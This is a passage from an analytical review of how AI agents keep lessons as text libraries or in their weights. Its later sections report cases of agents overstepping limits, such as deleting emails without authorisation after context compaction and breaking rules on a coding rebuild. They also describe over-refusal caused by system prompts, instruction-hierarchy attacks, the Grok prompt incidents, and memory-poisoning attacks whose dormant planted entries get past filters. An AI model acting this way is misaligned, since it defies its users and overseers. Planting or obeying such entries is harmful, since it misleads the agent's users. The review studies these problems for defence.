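A library also needs a way to correct or remove entries that turn out to be wrong. In *DeepEdu-F*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built a version of ACE whose Curator can revise, merge and delete entries as well as add them. It scored 80.5% on Formula, the test of financial calculations, compared with 70.0% for an ACE that could only add entries. On FiNER it scored 59.7%, compared with 53.6%. Some of the gain may come from another change, which let the Reflector read about earlier confirmed failures.

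Deleting entries that the model no longer needs makes the rest easier to find. *Beyond Gain* (2026) reports no detectable loss in performance from removing SkillsBench skills that a model could do without. *How Agent Skills Evolve* found that frequent updates were concentrated in a small group of complex skills tied to particular software projects, so a team can check those after every release and review general advice much less often.

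## Transfer to new tasks, changed facts and other models

A lesson can be correct, current and easy to find, yet help only with the tasks that produced it. In the shop, the rule about checking purchase dates might also help with toasters, though the agent learned it from kettles. It might still work after the agent has also learned to handle deliveries and invoices. It might help a different model, if the shop replaces the one behind its agent. Good results on one of these kinds of transfer are weak evidence about the others.

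Most papers test only whether lessons from practice tasks help with new tasks of the same kind. Zhang, Hu and colleagues gave ACE 1,000 practice cases from DDXPlus, a medical benchmark, and DeepSeek-V3.1's accuracy on new cases rose from 75.2% to 90.2%. Its accuracy on a test of writing database queries rose from 47.8% to 52.9%. They conclude that their approach carries over from finance to other fields. The method does, but ACE wrote a new playbook for each field, so these results don't show whether lessons about finance help with medicine.

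### How the Berkeley comparison works

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, the Berkeley-led paper from July 2026, tests more directly what happens when a model learns one thing after another. The model goes through several stages in a fixed order. At each stage, a learning method receives new examples and a fixed compute budget, and may change the weights, the prompt or an outside memory. The researchers then test the model on every stage, including both earlier stages and ones it has not yet reached.

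They ran eight methods, mainly on Qwen3-8B with its extended reasoning switched off:

- **Text:** GEPA, which evolves a prompt, and ACE, which adds entries to a playbook.
- **Imitation:** ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers, and SDFT, in which the model acts as its own teacher.
- **Reinforcement learning:** GRPO, and a method the paper labels SDPO.
- **Compressed context:** Cartridges, which trains a block of stored numbers to stand in for a long text, and In-place TTT, which adjusts some weights while the model reads an input and then resets them.

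Let R_i,j be the accuracy on stage j after the model has learned stages 1 to i, with i = 0 for the untrained model. For K stages, the paper defines two measures:

Backward transfer = (1 / (K − 1)) Σₖ (R_K,k − R_k,k), for k = 1 to K − 1

Forward transfer = (1 / (K − 1)) Σₖ (R_k−1,k − R_0,k), for k = 2 to K

Backward transfer is the model's final score on each earlier stage minus its score just after learning that stage, so a negative value means forgetting. Forward transfer is the model's score on a stage just before learning it minus the untrained model's score. It is positive if earlier stages helped with one the model had not yet practised.

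Suppose the shop's agent learns about refunds, then deliveries, then invoices, with these invented scores:

| After learning | Refunds | Deliveries | Invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| Refunds | 80% | 35% | 48% |
| Deliveries | 70% | 75% | 54% |
| Invoices | 60% | 65% | 85% |

Backward transfer = ((60 − 80) + (65 − 75)) / 2 = −15 points

Forward transfer = ((35 − 30) + (54 − 50)) / 2 = +4.5 points

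A figure for forgetting means little without a figure for how much the model learned. This agent had a backward transfer of −15 but ended well above its starting scores on all three jobs. A method that learned nothing would have a backward transfer of zero, which looks better. The researchers mostly plot accuracies rather than backward transfer.

### Two methods called SDPO

The paper describes SDPO as "sequential DPO". DPO, or direct preference optimisation, trains a model on pairs of answers, making the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. But in the work the paper cites for the method, *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026), SDPO stands for Self-Distillation Policy Optimization and does not use such pairs.

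In that method, the model answers a question and receives feedback, such as an error message. The same model then recalculates the probability of each token in its answer with the feedback in its prompt, and training moves the original probabilities towards the new ones. In one example, Qwen3-8B writes a function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." Adding this to the prompt lowers the probabilities of only the few tokens where the mistake lies. Hübotter and colleagues reached 48.8% with this method on a set of competitive programming problems, compared with 41.2% for GRPO.

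The appendix of *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* describes training on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring attempts, so the method was probably a form of DPO. "Pairwise training" is a safer name for it, and its results should not count for or against Hübotter's method.

### Unrelated subjects in sequence

In the first setting, the model learned to call software tools, then to answer financial questions from the FinQA benchmark, and then to answer biology questions. Each stage had 500 training examples.

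GEPA's performance on FinQA rose by almost 40% during the finance stage, then lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. ACE followed the same pattern but was slightly more stable. SDFT was the only method that finished at or above its starting score in all three subjects. Pairwise training finished above its starting scores in finance and biology. Cartridges and In-place TTT learned little in any subject.

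GEPA forgets because each stage starts from the previous stage's prompt and keeps whichever rewrites score best on the current subject, so nothing rewards preserving financial advice during the biology stage. Some of the lost points may also reflect confusion about formatting, since the subjects require different answer formats and an answer in the wrong format scores zero. FinQA answers must be a number in a box, and biology answers must be a letter between two tags.

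ACE keeps its entries separate but puts the whole playbook in the prompt every time, so the model sees advice on biology even when the question is about finance. *RIZZ* warned of a similar problem with shared playbooks.

A developer could avoid most of this loss by saving the finance prompt. The weights have not changed, so the old prompt would restore the old accuracy. If the invented scores in the table came from evolving a prompt, the shop could keep all three versions, use the right one for each job, and score 80%, 75% and 85% instead of 60%, 65% and 85%. If software chose the refund prompt for nine in ten refund requests and the final prompt for the rest, accuracy on refunds would be 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 60 = 78%.

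The comparison carried one prompt or playbook through all the stages and didn't test keeping subjects separate, as Agent Skills and the branches in *RIZZ* are designed to do. Developers can also separate subjects in training by saving a LoRA for each one. The experiment therefore supports only the conclusion that rewriting a single prompt for each new subject causes more forgetting than training a single model with SDFT.

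Training was also handicapped, because each stage allowed only about 16 updates to the weights. Ordinary imitation used a tenth of SDFT's learning rate because the model collapsed at the higher one. The test sets were small, with 50 questions on tools, 128 on finance and 68 on biology. At an accuracy of 60%, chance typically moves a score on 50 questions by about √(0.24 / 50) ≈ 7 points. GEPA's rise and fall is probably too large to be luck, but small differences between the methods could be.

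### Facts that change

The second setting tests whether a model can replace an outdated fact without disturbing others. The researchers compared copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026 and collected facts that changed from one copy to the next, such as the cities twinned with São Paulo. Each of the three stages had 500 changed facts for training and 50 for testing. The researchers used another 50 facts, which had stayed the same throughout, to detect damage.

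They scored answers by their overlap with the correct words. If P is the share of the model's words that are correct and R the share of the correct words that it gave, then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the correct answer is "Buenos Aires" and the model writes "Buenos Aires Province", precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8. In the main test, an answer counted as correct if its F1 was at least 0.5.

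GEPA scored highest on changed facts, with 0.18 in the first stage and 0.24 in the third, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT, the most reliable method in the first setting, fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 on unchanged facts. GRPO gained 1.6 points on average and was the only weight-updating method that did not improve on one kind of fact while getting worse on the other.

These results depend heavily on the data. Many Wikipedia edits only reformat a name or reorder a list, so there is no new fact to learn. The researchers built a cleaner version by keeping only types of fact with a single clear answer, using a language model to reject cosmetic edits, and giving partial credit. On this version, SDFT no longer damaged unchanged facts, but neither it nor ordinary imitation learned the changed ones. GRPO and pairwise training did slightly better, reaching about 0.22 in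 the last stage, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model in the pairwise comparison.

The low scores may be due more to the test than to the methods. If the 50 test facts are separate from the 500 training facts, memorising the training facts won't provide the test answers. Learning São Paulo's new twin city doesn't help a model name the head of a particular company. GEPA may also have had an advantage, because it received its rewards on validation facts, according to the paper, and could write the new facts into its prompt.

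A strategy library is an odd place to store hundreds of unrelated facts. The usual way to handle changed facts is to retrieve an up-to-date document, and none of the eight methods does that.

### Share prices from company filings

The third setting tests whether a model can gradually learn a weak pattern from several years of data. The model reads a company's annual filing, usually 10,000 to 13,000 tokens long, and predicts whether the share price will rise or fall over the next 30 days. The researchers trained it one year at a time from 2015 to 2020, on about 500 filings per year. After each year, they tested it on both earlier and later years.

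SDFT's accuracy of about 62% on future years, where ACE, GEPA and GRPO did badly, is weaker evidence for training on faint signals than it appears. The tests covered only 2015 to 2020, with 50 filings from each year, so 2020 was the only future year left after training on 2019. If the 62% was measured at that stage, it represents 31 correct predictions out of 50. Random guessing would get 25 right on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.5. A model could also score 62% by giving the same answer every time, if 31 of the 50 share prices moved in the direction it predicted.

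SDFT also stayed at about 50% on past years, including those it had trained on. A model that had found a lasting pattern should do better than chance on past years as well as future ones. Cartridges were steadier, scoring 55% to 58% on both past and future years.

GEPA seems to have failed on this task mainly because its search didn't find good text, rather than because of the limits of text itself. It filled its prompt with general advice on financial analysis. The researchers found that simply reading certain parts of each filing, such as the financial statements and management's discussion of results, produced a profit in simulated trading before the Covid pandemic. That rule fits in one sentence, but GEPA didn't find it. The researchers may, however, have chosen those sections with hindsight.

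### Chains of web tasks

In the fourth setting, each task depends on what the agent did in the previous one. In Gmail, for example, the agent might create a label, rename it and then apply the renamed label to a particular email. A program checks the state of the app after each step, and a chain of tasks succeeds only if every step does.

An ACE playbook raised Qwen3-32B's success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. It also helped on chains of one, five and ten steps, though by less. If each step succeeded independently with probability p, a three-step chain would succeed with probability p³, and the improvement would correspond to a rise in p from about 0.69 to 0.77. Over ten steps, these values give success rates of 2% and 8%, which is why even a useful playbook makes little visible difference on long chains. In practice, later steps are probably harder, because the agent has to work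 through a longer record of its own actions.

This result shows that ACE can help on the kind of task it practised, but not that its lessons transfer to new tasks. The playbook came from about 25 to 30 chains, the appendix mentions "no held-out test", and each score covers five runs on 30 chains, so the agent may well have been tested on the chains it had learned from.

Training also helped in this setting. After fine-tuning on 1,224 successful three-step attempts by a Qwen3-32B agent, Qwen3-8B succeeded on 40% of three-step chains, compared with 32.4% for Qwen3-32B without a playbook. The smaller model probably did better because it was trained only on the larger model's successful attempts.

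The four settings give less support to the paper's preference for weight updates than its summary suggests. Text strategies clearly did worse when one prompt had to cover several subjects, but neither text nor weight updates handled changed facts well. The share-price result rests on few filings, and both approaches did well on the web tasks. The paper also warns that larger models, or models that reason at length, might behave differently.

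### One library for each subject

*Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* reaches the opposite conclusion, but its comparison did not require text learned on one subject to help on another. Cai and colleagues tested two specialised models, ReTool (trained on mathematics) and MiroThinker (trained on web search), outside those subjects. The table also includes the untrained models' scores, taken from elsewhere in the paper.

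| Model | Learned from | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Nothing | 29.6% | 23.1% | 31.9% |
| ReTool (Qwen2.5-32B) | Mathematics, in weights | 67.0% | 49.3% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | Nothing | 29.1% | 19.5% | – |
| MiroThinker (Qwen3-32B) | Web search, in weights | 43.5% | 36.8% | 53.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Nothing | 80.0% | 67.9% | 63.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | A library for each subject | 82.7% | 73.3% | 67.8% |

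Training an agent for one job can make it worse at others, and a company that assumed they were unaffected could miss the decline. ReTool, for example, more than doubled its score in mathematics, but its web-search score fell from 31.9% to 18.3%.

MiroThinker is a less convincing example. As Cai and colleagues point out, it does much worse than ReTool in mathematics, but it still does better than the untrained Qwen3-32B. This isn't proof that web training improved its mathematics, because the untrained scores come from Qwen3-32B's non-thinking mode and MiroThinker may have reasoned at greater length. Still, only one of the two trained models shows a clear loss outside its subject.

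The frozen DeepSeek model did well in both mathematics and web search, but it used a separate library drawn from each subject. Swapping libraries prevents lessons from interfering with each other. It doesn't test whether lessons transfer between subjects. To test that, the researchers would have needed to give the agent the mathematics library during a web search.

The same method could be applied to the trained models. A system that sent mathematics to ReTool and web searches to MiroThinker would score 67.0% on AIME 2024 and 53.6% on web search, with no interference. Storing two text libraries takes far fewer resources than running two 32-billion-weight models, although separate LoRAs on one shared model would narrow the gap. Both approaches need a way to choose the right library or model for each request. This is easy when every request is clearly either a competition problem or a web search,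 but harder when a customer wants a refund on one order and has a question about the delivery of another.

The libraries transferred to new tasks within each subject, since the practice problems came from different collections than the test questions. Their gains in mathematics were modest compared with ReTool's, but they did not reduce performance on web search as ReTool did.

### The same material in the prompt and in the weights

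Prompting and training can be compared more fairly by giving one model the same material both ways. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) does this with Gemini 1.5 Flash, either placing facts in the prompt or fine-tuning the model on them. The facts were invented so that the model could not already know the answers.

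Some of the facts were comparisons between made-up things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". The test was whether the model would conclude that glon are less dangerous than femp. Other tests required the model to combine two statements, such as "all glon are yomp" and "all troff are glon", to conclude that all troff are yomp. A larger set described 110 categories of animals and objects, with made-up words for their names and properties.

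Putting the facts in the prompt generally worked better than fine-tuning the model on them. The difference was greatest in a test with fictional celebrities, where the facts went from name to description and the model had to choose the right name for a description. It was almost always right with the facts in its prompt and almost always wrong after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model did worse than guessing because it preferred names it had practised producing, which appeared among the wrong options. The advantage of prompting was smaller on the made-up comparisons. When a category had only one known fact, and everything else had to follow from it, having the facts in the prompt helped very little.

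Another experiment used an invented procedure for transforming mathematical expressions, which is closer to a strategy than a fact about a celebrity is. The model had to apply combinations of rules that it had not seen together. Putting the examples in the prompt again worked better than fine-tuning on them, especially when there were few.

Text in the prompt may not always generalise better than fine-tuning. A prompt can usefully hold only so much text. With the largest sets, Lampinen and colleagues gave the model only an eighth of the documents at a time, because longer contexts made it perform worse. Better training data also removed much of the difference. They had a model read the facts and write out rephrasings, reversals and other conclusions, then added these to the training examples. Fine-tuning on this larger set often did better than putting the original facts in the prompt.

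The shop could do the same before training its refund policy into a model. Given "We accept returns for 30 days", a model could write that a kettle bought 47 days ago does not qualify, and that any order that qualifies is at most 30 days old. This fits Saka's finding that a model trained on examples of a rule could apply it, while a model trained on the statement alone could only recite it. Lampinen and several colleagues have since continued this line of work in *Latent learning* (2025), which *Programming by Backprop* (2025) cites. *Latent learning* presents a memory of particular experiences as a complement to learning in the weights, because it lets a model reuse those experiences flexibly.

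For agents, the closest equivalent is *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian, 2025). A GPT-4o-mini agent practised on a set of tasks and saved complete records of its successes. At each step of a new task, it retrieved the most similar records and read them before acting. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the same records and tested it without examples in its prompt.

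| Benchmark | Practice tasks | A few human examples in the prompt | Agent's own successes in the prompt | Fine-tuned on the same successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 3,500 | 73% | 93% | 96% |
| Wordcraft (combining elements) | about 4,000 | 55% | 69% | 74% |
| InterCode-SQL (database queries) | 800 | 75% | 82% | 79% |

Both routes transferred well to tasks the agent had not practised, with small differences between them. Another way of selecting records reached 72% on Wordcraft, which would reduce fine-tuning's lead there to 2 points. Fine-tuning did better on the two benchmarks with thousands of practice tasks and worse on the one with 800. This is consistent with training needing more data, but three benchmarks are too few to establish it. The agent also stored records of whole attempts, not lessons drawn from them, so a strategy library might do better or worse.

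Saving successes from only 100 practice tasks raised the agent's score on ALFWorld to 84%. Sarukkai and colleagues found that most of the improvement came from the first quarter of the practice tasks. An agent facing a new kind of task can therefore benefit from stored text long before it has enough examples for training.

### Moving a library to another model

Letta's case for text depends partly on being able to keep a library when the model changes. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues moved ACE from DeepSeek-V3.1 to GPT-5.1, GPT-OSS-120B or Llama 3.3 70B, they used the new model in all three of ACE's roles, so it wrote its own playbook. Their results show that the method works with different models, but not whether a playbook written by one model helps another.

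One of their other tests comes closer. On FiNER, the test of labelling financial documents, they kept DeepSeek-V3.1 as the agent and changed only the Reflector, the role that draws lessons from each attempt. Accuracy was 78.3% when DeepSeek reflected on its own attempts, 78.5% with GPT-5.1 as the Reflector and 76.6% with GPT-OSS-120B, compared with 70.7% without a playbook. A model can evidently use advice that another model worked out. But the advice concerned DeepSeek's mistakes, and DeepSeek decided what to add to the playbook.

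*Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* tested finished libraries directly by giving three weaker models the text that ACE and the paper's own method, MCE, had prepared for DeepSeek-V3.1. Besides FiNER, the tests involved diagnosing diseases from symptoms and predicting criminal charges in Chinese legal cases. Each table cell gives the scores with no library, with ACE's playbook and with MCE's text.

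| Model | FiNER | Diagnosis | Criminal charges (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 58 / 71 / 75% | 63.7 / 79.2 / 89.2% | 0.36 / 0.65 / 0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 / 71 / 74% | 65.1 / 68.4 / 82.1% | 0.24 / 0.19 / 0.27 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59 / 63 / 71% | 65.6 / 72.2 / 80.2% | 0.27 / 0.32 / 0.45 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 17 / 64 / 65% | 51.9 / 51.4 / 70.3% | 0.01 / 0.00 / 0.03 |

MCE's text helped every weaker model on every test, while ACE's playbook helped in six of nine cases. On the criminal charges test, the playbook that nearly doubled DeepSeek's score lowered Llama's. The researchers suggest that ACE's playbooks are too long for smaller models and too closely tied to DeepSeek's particular mistakes. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers didn't test them separately.

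The paper reports an average gain of 172.6% for Gemma with MCE's text, which exaggerates the benefit. It averages three relative gains, and two of them start from very low scores:

(48 / 17 + 18.4 / 51.9 + 0.02 / 0.01) / 3 ≈ (282% + 35% + 200%) / 3 ≈ 172%

The 200% gain is a rise from 0.01 to 0.03 on a test that Gemma fails almost completely with or without help. The researchers also left out a chemistry test because the task was too hard for the smaller models and the libraries were too long for them to use effectively. Leaving it out was reasonable for comparing ACE with MCE, but a library that a new model can't use has failed to transfer.

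A borrowed library may still be better than one a weak model writes for itself. Llama gained 15 points on FiNER with DeepSeek's ACE playbook, but in tests by Zhang, Hu and colleagues it gained only 2.4 points, from 62.5% to 64.9%, with a playbook it had written itself. The two papers used different starting prompts and test questions, so the comparison is rough. In ExpeL, GPT-3.5 also did better with insights from GPT-4 than with its own.

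All of this concerns text that moves from a stronger model to weaker ones, but a developer who upgrades moves it from a weaker model to a stronger one. The stronger model can probably read and follow an old playbook, but it may no longer need it, and SkillForge's records show that fixed procedures can hold back an agent that has become too capable to need them. The developer should therefore test the new model with and without the old library before deciding whether to keep it.

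## When the stored text is missing, contradicted or tampered with

A lesson stored as text can be lost through poor retrieval, but it can also fail after it reaches the prompt. It can drop out of the prompt, lose influence as the conversation grows, or conflict with what a customer writes. Someone can also plant a false entry. Training a lesson into the weights prevents some of these failures and introduces others.

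### Instructions lost in summaries

When an agent's context is nearly full, its software usually has a model summarise the work so far, then continues from the summary. Developers call this *compaction*. An instruction left out of the summary no longer affects the agent.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested this with an agent that could read and delete emails. The user asked it to suggest deletions but not to delete anything until told to. Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, software compacted it and sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletions. The agent deleted no emails before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted at least one afterwards in 30 of them.

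The summary kept the user's instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. The remaining deletions may have another cause, because a summary can also change the task. In one session, the summary turned a request for suggestions into a request to delete promotional emails.

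In larger tests, Wang and colleagues inserted an instruction at the start of long conversations, and the summaries kept it only 17% of the time on average. In the shop, the agent checks the purchase date 90% of the time with the entry and 25% without it. If the entry survived that rarely, the agent would check the date in only

0.17 × 0.9 + 0.83 × 0.25 ≈ 36%

of later refund requests. These tests were harder than most real use, since two of the three sets joined unrelated conversations together. But no summariser kept more than 28.6% of the instructions that came from real GitHub issues.

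Summaries by stronger models also omit instructions. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), agents had to rebuild a program under three rules: no copying the original, no internet access, and no wrapping the original in new code. On average, summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73 of the three rules, those by GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76, and those by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51. The summarising prompt included an explicit request for constraints that should persist.

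Across the models, an average of 0.92 of the three rules were missing after the first compaction and 1.93 after the tenth. If every compaction removed the same share of the surviving rules, about 2.9 would be missing by the tenth. The slower loss probably reflects differences between models, since Claude never dropped all three. The agents that broke the rules started before the first compaction, so the missing text doesn't explain the cheating. The email experiment is better evidence that losing an instruction changes behaviour.

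Salle and colleagues also examined 269 instructions from 44 real programming sessions. Summaries dropped 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. This is a problem for strategy libraries because most of their entries describe how to work. A developer might not notice the loss from test scores, since the two models with the largest context windows scored about the same on their tasks however often compaction happened.

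Unlike a user's passing instruction, a library entry also exists outside the conversation, so software can inject it again after every compaction. Entries in the system prompt usually survive anyway, because the software places that prompt beside the new summary, but a skill that the agent opened halfway through a job may not. Wang and colleagues kept more than 90% of instructions by extracting them into a separate list and adding the list to each summary. In *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026), removing the system's separate store for standing instructions lowered the score for following them from 8.18 to 1.95.

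### Long conversations and new wording

An instruction can lose influence while it is still in the context. *Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes this gradual fading from deletion by compaction. The two problems need different remedies, since restoring deleted text won't help when the instruction is still there but has little effect on the model's output.

In *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark of 50-turn conversations, models followed even a single instruction given at the start less often as the conversation went on. In three of the benchmark's settings, accuracy fell by up to 12% but remained fairly high at turn 50. Models did worse when instructions accumulated over the conversation than when they arrived together, and the settings with accumulating instructions became the hardest once a third instruction appeared. An agent that opens one skill after another during a job accumulates instructions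 in a similar way.

Changing an entry's text can have effects that its author did not intend. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models the same requests with different system prompts, some stressing refusal and others stressing direct answers. They wanted to know whether a prompt makes a model better at recognising unsafe requests or merely readier to refuse. Let H be the share of unsafe requests it refuses and F the share of safe ones it refuses. The function z converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve:

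d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

A higher d′ means the model separates the two kinds of request better. A lower c means it refuses more of both.

The prompts mostly changed c, which averaged 0.302 with prompts that stressed refusal and 0.553 with prompts that stressed answering. It was higher with the answering prompts in all 13 models. The effects on d′ were smaller and less consistent. If d′ stays at 2.4, a c of 0.302 means refusing 82% of unsafe requests and 6.7% of safe ones, while a c of 0.553 means refusing 74% and 4.0%. More explicit prompts also increased refusals without reliably improving d′.

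These results are tentative because the newest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, answered only 28 to 30 requests per prompt condition, and a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, classified the responses. Still, they suggest that if the shop added "Be strict about refunds" to its library, the agent would probably turn down more valid requests along with the invalid ones. The entry about purchase dates is more useful because it tells the agent to look up the fact that distinguishes valid requests from invalid ones.

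Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning has had mixed effects. *Read and Ignore* (2026) gave small models open-ended freedom in simulated public services. Qwen2.5-7B asked for an instruction in 60% of runs with the original prompt, 0% with one rewording and 100% with another. Each version was run only ten times, but those differences are too large to be chance. The general type of behaviour stayed the same for each model. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reworded 262 prompts, after two other models had rejected any rewording that altered the meaning, and found no statistically reliable change in how four models made protective choices. A developer who rewrites an entry should therefore measure its effect again, even if the new version reads like the old one.

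### Ranking instructions by source

Sometimes the entry is present and clear, but a customer contradicts it: "Promise me the refund now and check the date later." Developers want the model to give some sources more weight than others, usually in the order system, developer, user, then tool results. This order is known as the *instruction hierarchy*.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the order precisely. Let B₀ contain every possible response, and let Cᵢ contain the responses that the i-th source allows, starting with the highest-ranked. Then

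Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if any response satisfies both

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, otherwise

In the shop, the developer's instructions forbid any promise before a date check. If the customer asks for a reply in Spanish, the agent writes in Spanish, because it can do so and still follow those instructions. It ignores a request for an immediate promise, because no response could satisfy both the request and the instructions.

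Writing this order into the prompt helped little in earlier tests summarised in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026). Models in those tests responded more to claims of social authority than to the intended ranking. Long conversations make the problem worse. In *IHDec* (2026), adherence was lowest when users had contradicted the system instructions twice. The model tends to continue patterns in the conversation, including disobedience to the developer.

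Guo and colleagues, at OpenAI, therefore trained the ranking into the weights of GPT-5-Mini:

1. They wrote simple tasks with a high-ranked instruction, such as keeping a PIN secret, and a short program to grade the response. The tasks were easy so that a failure would reflect poor ranking rather than lack of ability.
2. During training, a second model wrote lower-ranked messages that conflicted with the instruction, tried them on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revised them.
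3. Reinforcement learning rewarded GPT-5-Mini for responses that followed the higher-ranked instruction.
4. Some tasks contained harmless requests that looked forbidden. Refusing these earned no reward, which discouraged the model from refusing everything.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness on 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Robustness to people who adapted their attacks | 63.8% | 88.2% |
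| Unsafe behaviour with a safety policy in the system prompt | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| Robustness when system and developer instructions conflict | 86% | 86% |
| Chat win rate against OpenAI's o1 | 71% | 66% |

The model also improved on attacks and tasks it had not practised, though its chat quality fell slightly. OpenAI tested its own model, partly on private benchmarks, and people determined to break the hierarchy still succeeded in about one attempt in eight. Even so, the results are good evidence that changing the weights can make prompt text more dependable. How strongly a model follows an instruction in the prompt depends partly on what training has taught it about the instruction's source.

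Agents may need more than four ranks. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models on 853 tasks in which conflicting instructions were labelled with up to 12 levels of priority. Leading models of early 2026 passed only about 40% of the tasks. To pass, a model had to satisfy every winning instruction. The programming tasks had six of these on average, so a model that handled each correctly 86% of the time would pass about 40% (0.86⁶), even if its code always worked. But accuracy also fell when Zhang and colleagues added levels without making the tasks harder in other ways. Changing only how the prompt expressed the priorities lowered the scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by over 8%.

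If software puts a strategy library entry in the system prompt, as ReasoningBank does, the entry gets high priority even if a model wrote it after misreading a customer's message. If the agent instead reads the entry from a file through a tool, a model trained to distrust tool results may ignore good advice. Separate priority levels for reviewed and unreviewed entries would help, but current models don't reliably follow such fine distinctions.

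In *The Alignment Problem in Context*, Millière (2023) argues that this weakness is inherent in language models. Their ability to learn from context makes them useful but also lets a harmful prompt redirect them, so removing the weakness would severely damage that ability. OpenAI's results count against the strongest version of this argument, since GPT-5-Mini became much harder to redirect while its science and mathematics scores held steady. The results don't refute it, because some attacks still worked.

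### Grok in May and July 2025

Two incidents with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, show that a few lines of text can change how a deployed model behaves. Grok answers users publicly on the social network X, so the changes were quickly visible.

At 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone altered Grok's system prompt. xAI later said an employee had made an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Newsday (2025) reports that these included questions about a streaming service's name change, video games and baseball. The computer scientist Jen Golbeck posted a photo from a dog show, asked "is this true?" and received a reply about attacks on white farmers.

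xAI stopped the behaviour the same day and explained it late on Thursday. The company said that the employee had avoided its normal review process. It promised stricter checks and began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub. It had already faced a similar problem in February, when the prompt told Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI co-founder said the company removed that instruction as soon as users pointed it out, according to Fortune (2025).

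The more serious incident began at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, when a software update added old instructions to Grok's prompt. Over the next day, Grok praised Adolf Hitler, posted antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot, according to the company's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

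xAI tested the prompt to find the lines responsible, in a process it described as "multiple ablations and experiments". Willison (2025) reproduces the results. One line told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and a third to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. xAI concluded that these lines led Grok to ignore its core values in some cases and repeat the views of earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones. It removed the old code, published the new prompt, and turned Grok's account back on as it issued its explanation.

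A high-ranked instruction told Grok to follow the tone of users' posts, which gave low-ranked text more influence. Better ranking alone might not fix this weakness, because a model that obeyed the hierarchy perfectly could still have gone wrong by following that instruction.

The cause of the July incident is less certain than its timing. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, points to a different instruction, added over the 4 July weekend, to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". xAI's list doesn't include it. The company had an interest in blaming a few lines of text and, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, emphasised that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". Even if the change was independent of the model, the model may still have contributed to the incident, since the same lines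 might have had much less effect on different weights.

Removing the lines was much faster than retraining a model would have been. But xAI could act only after someone noticed the problem, and by then millions of people could have seen the posts. A shared strategy library has the same strength and weakness, because an edit reaches every agent that uses it, whether the edit is a correction or a mistake.

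### Planted entries

An outsider can sometimes change an agent's stored text without access to its prompt. If the agent reads a malicious document and saves part of it as a lesson, that lesson can influence later sessions in which nobody opens the document. Security researchers call this *memory poisoning*. Unlike an ordinary malicious message, which has no effect after the session ends, the saved lesson remains until a person or program deletes it.

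*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and Minnich, 2026) tracked malicious memory entries through 155 long series of sessions in four domains. All five memory systems tested were susceptible, though the effects on later behaviour varied substantially. Adapting the malicious text to a particular memory system made it more effective, so a system that passes a general test may still fail against an attacker who has studied it.

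It is less clear how often these attacks would succeed in ordinary use. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) discusses an earlier study in which attacks stored false entries over 95% of the time and changed behaviour over 70% of the time on most datasets, but notes that those tests largely used idealised conditions. In a library full of genuine entries, for example, the retrieval step might find many better matches than the planted one.

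The tested defences are incomplete. One approach checks each entry before saving it, but *MemPoison* (2026) found that such checks became much less effective once the attack went beyond a single, directly false entry. Some planted entries stayed inactive until a particular situation arose, and others did harm only in combination. The planted entries in the earlier study also got past content filters and memory cleaning, apparently because each one looked like reasonable advice. In the shop, "Refund orders from this supplier without a date check" might be a genuine policy or a planted entry, and nobody could tell from the sentence alone.

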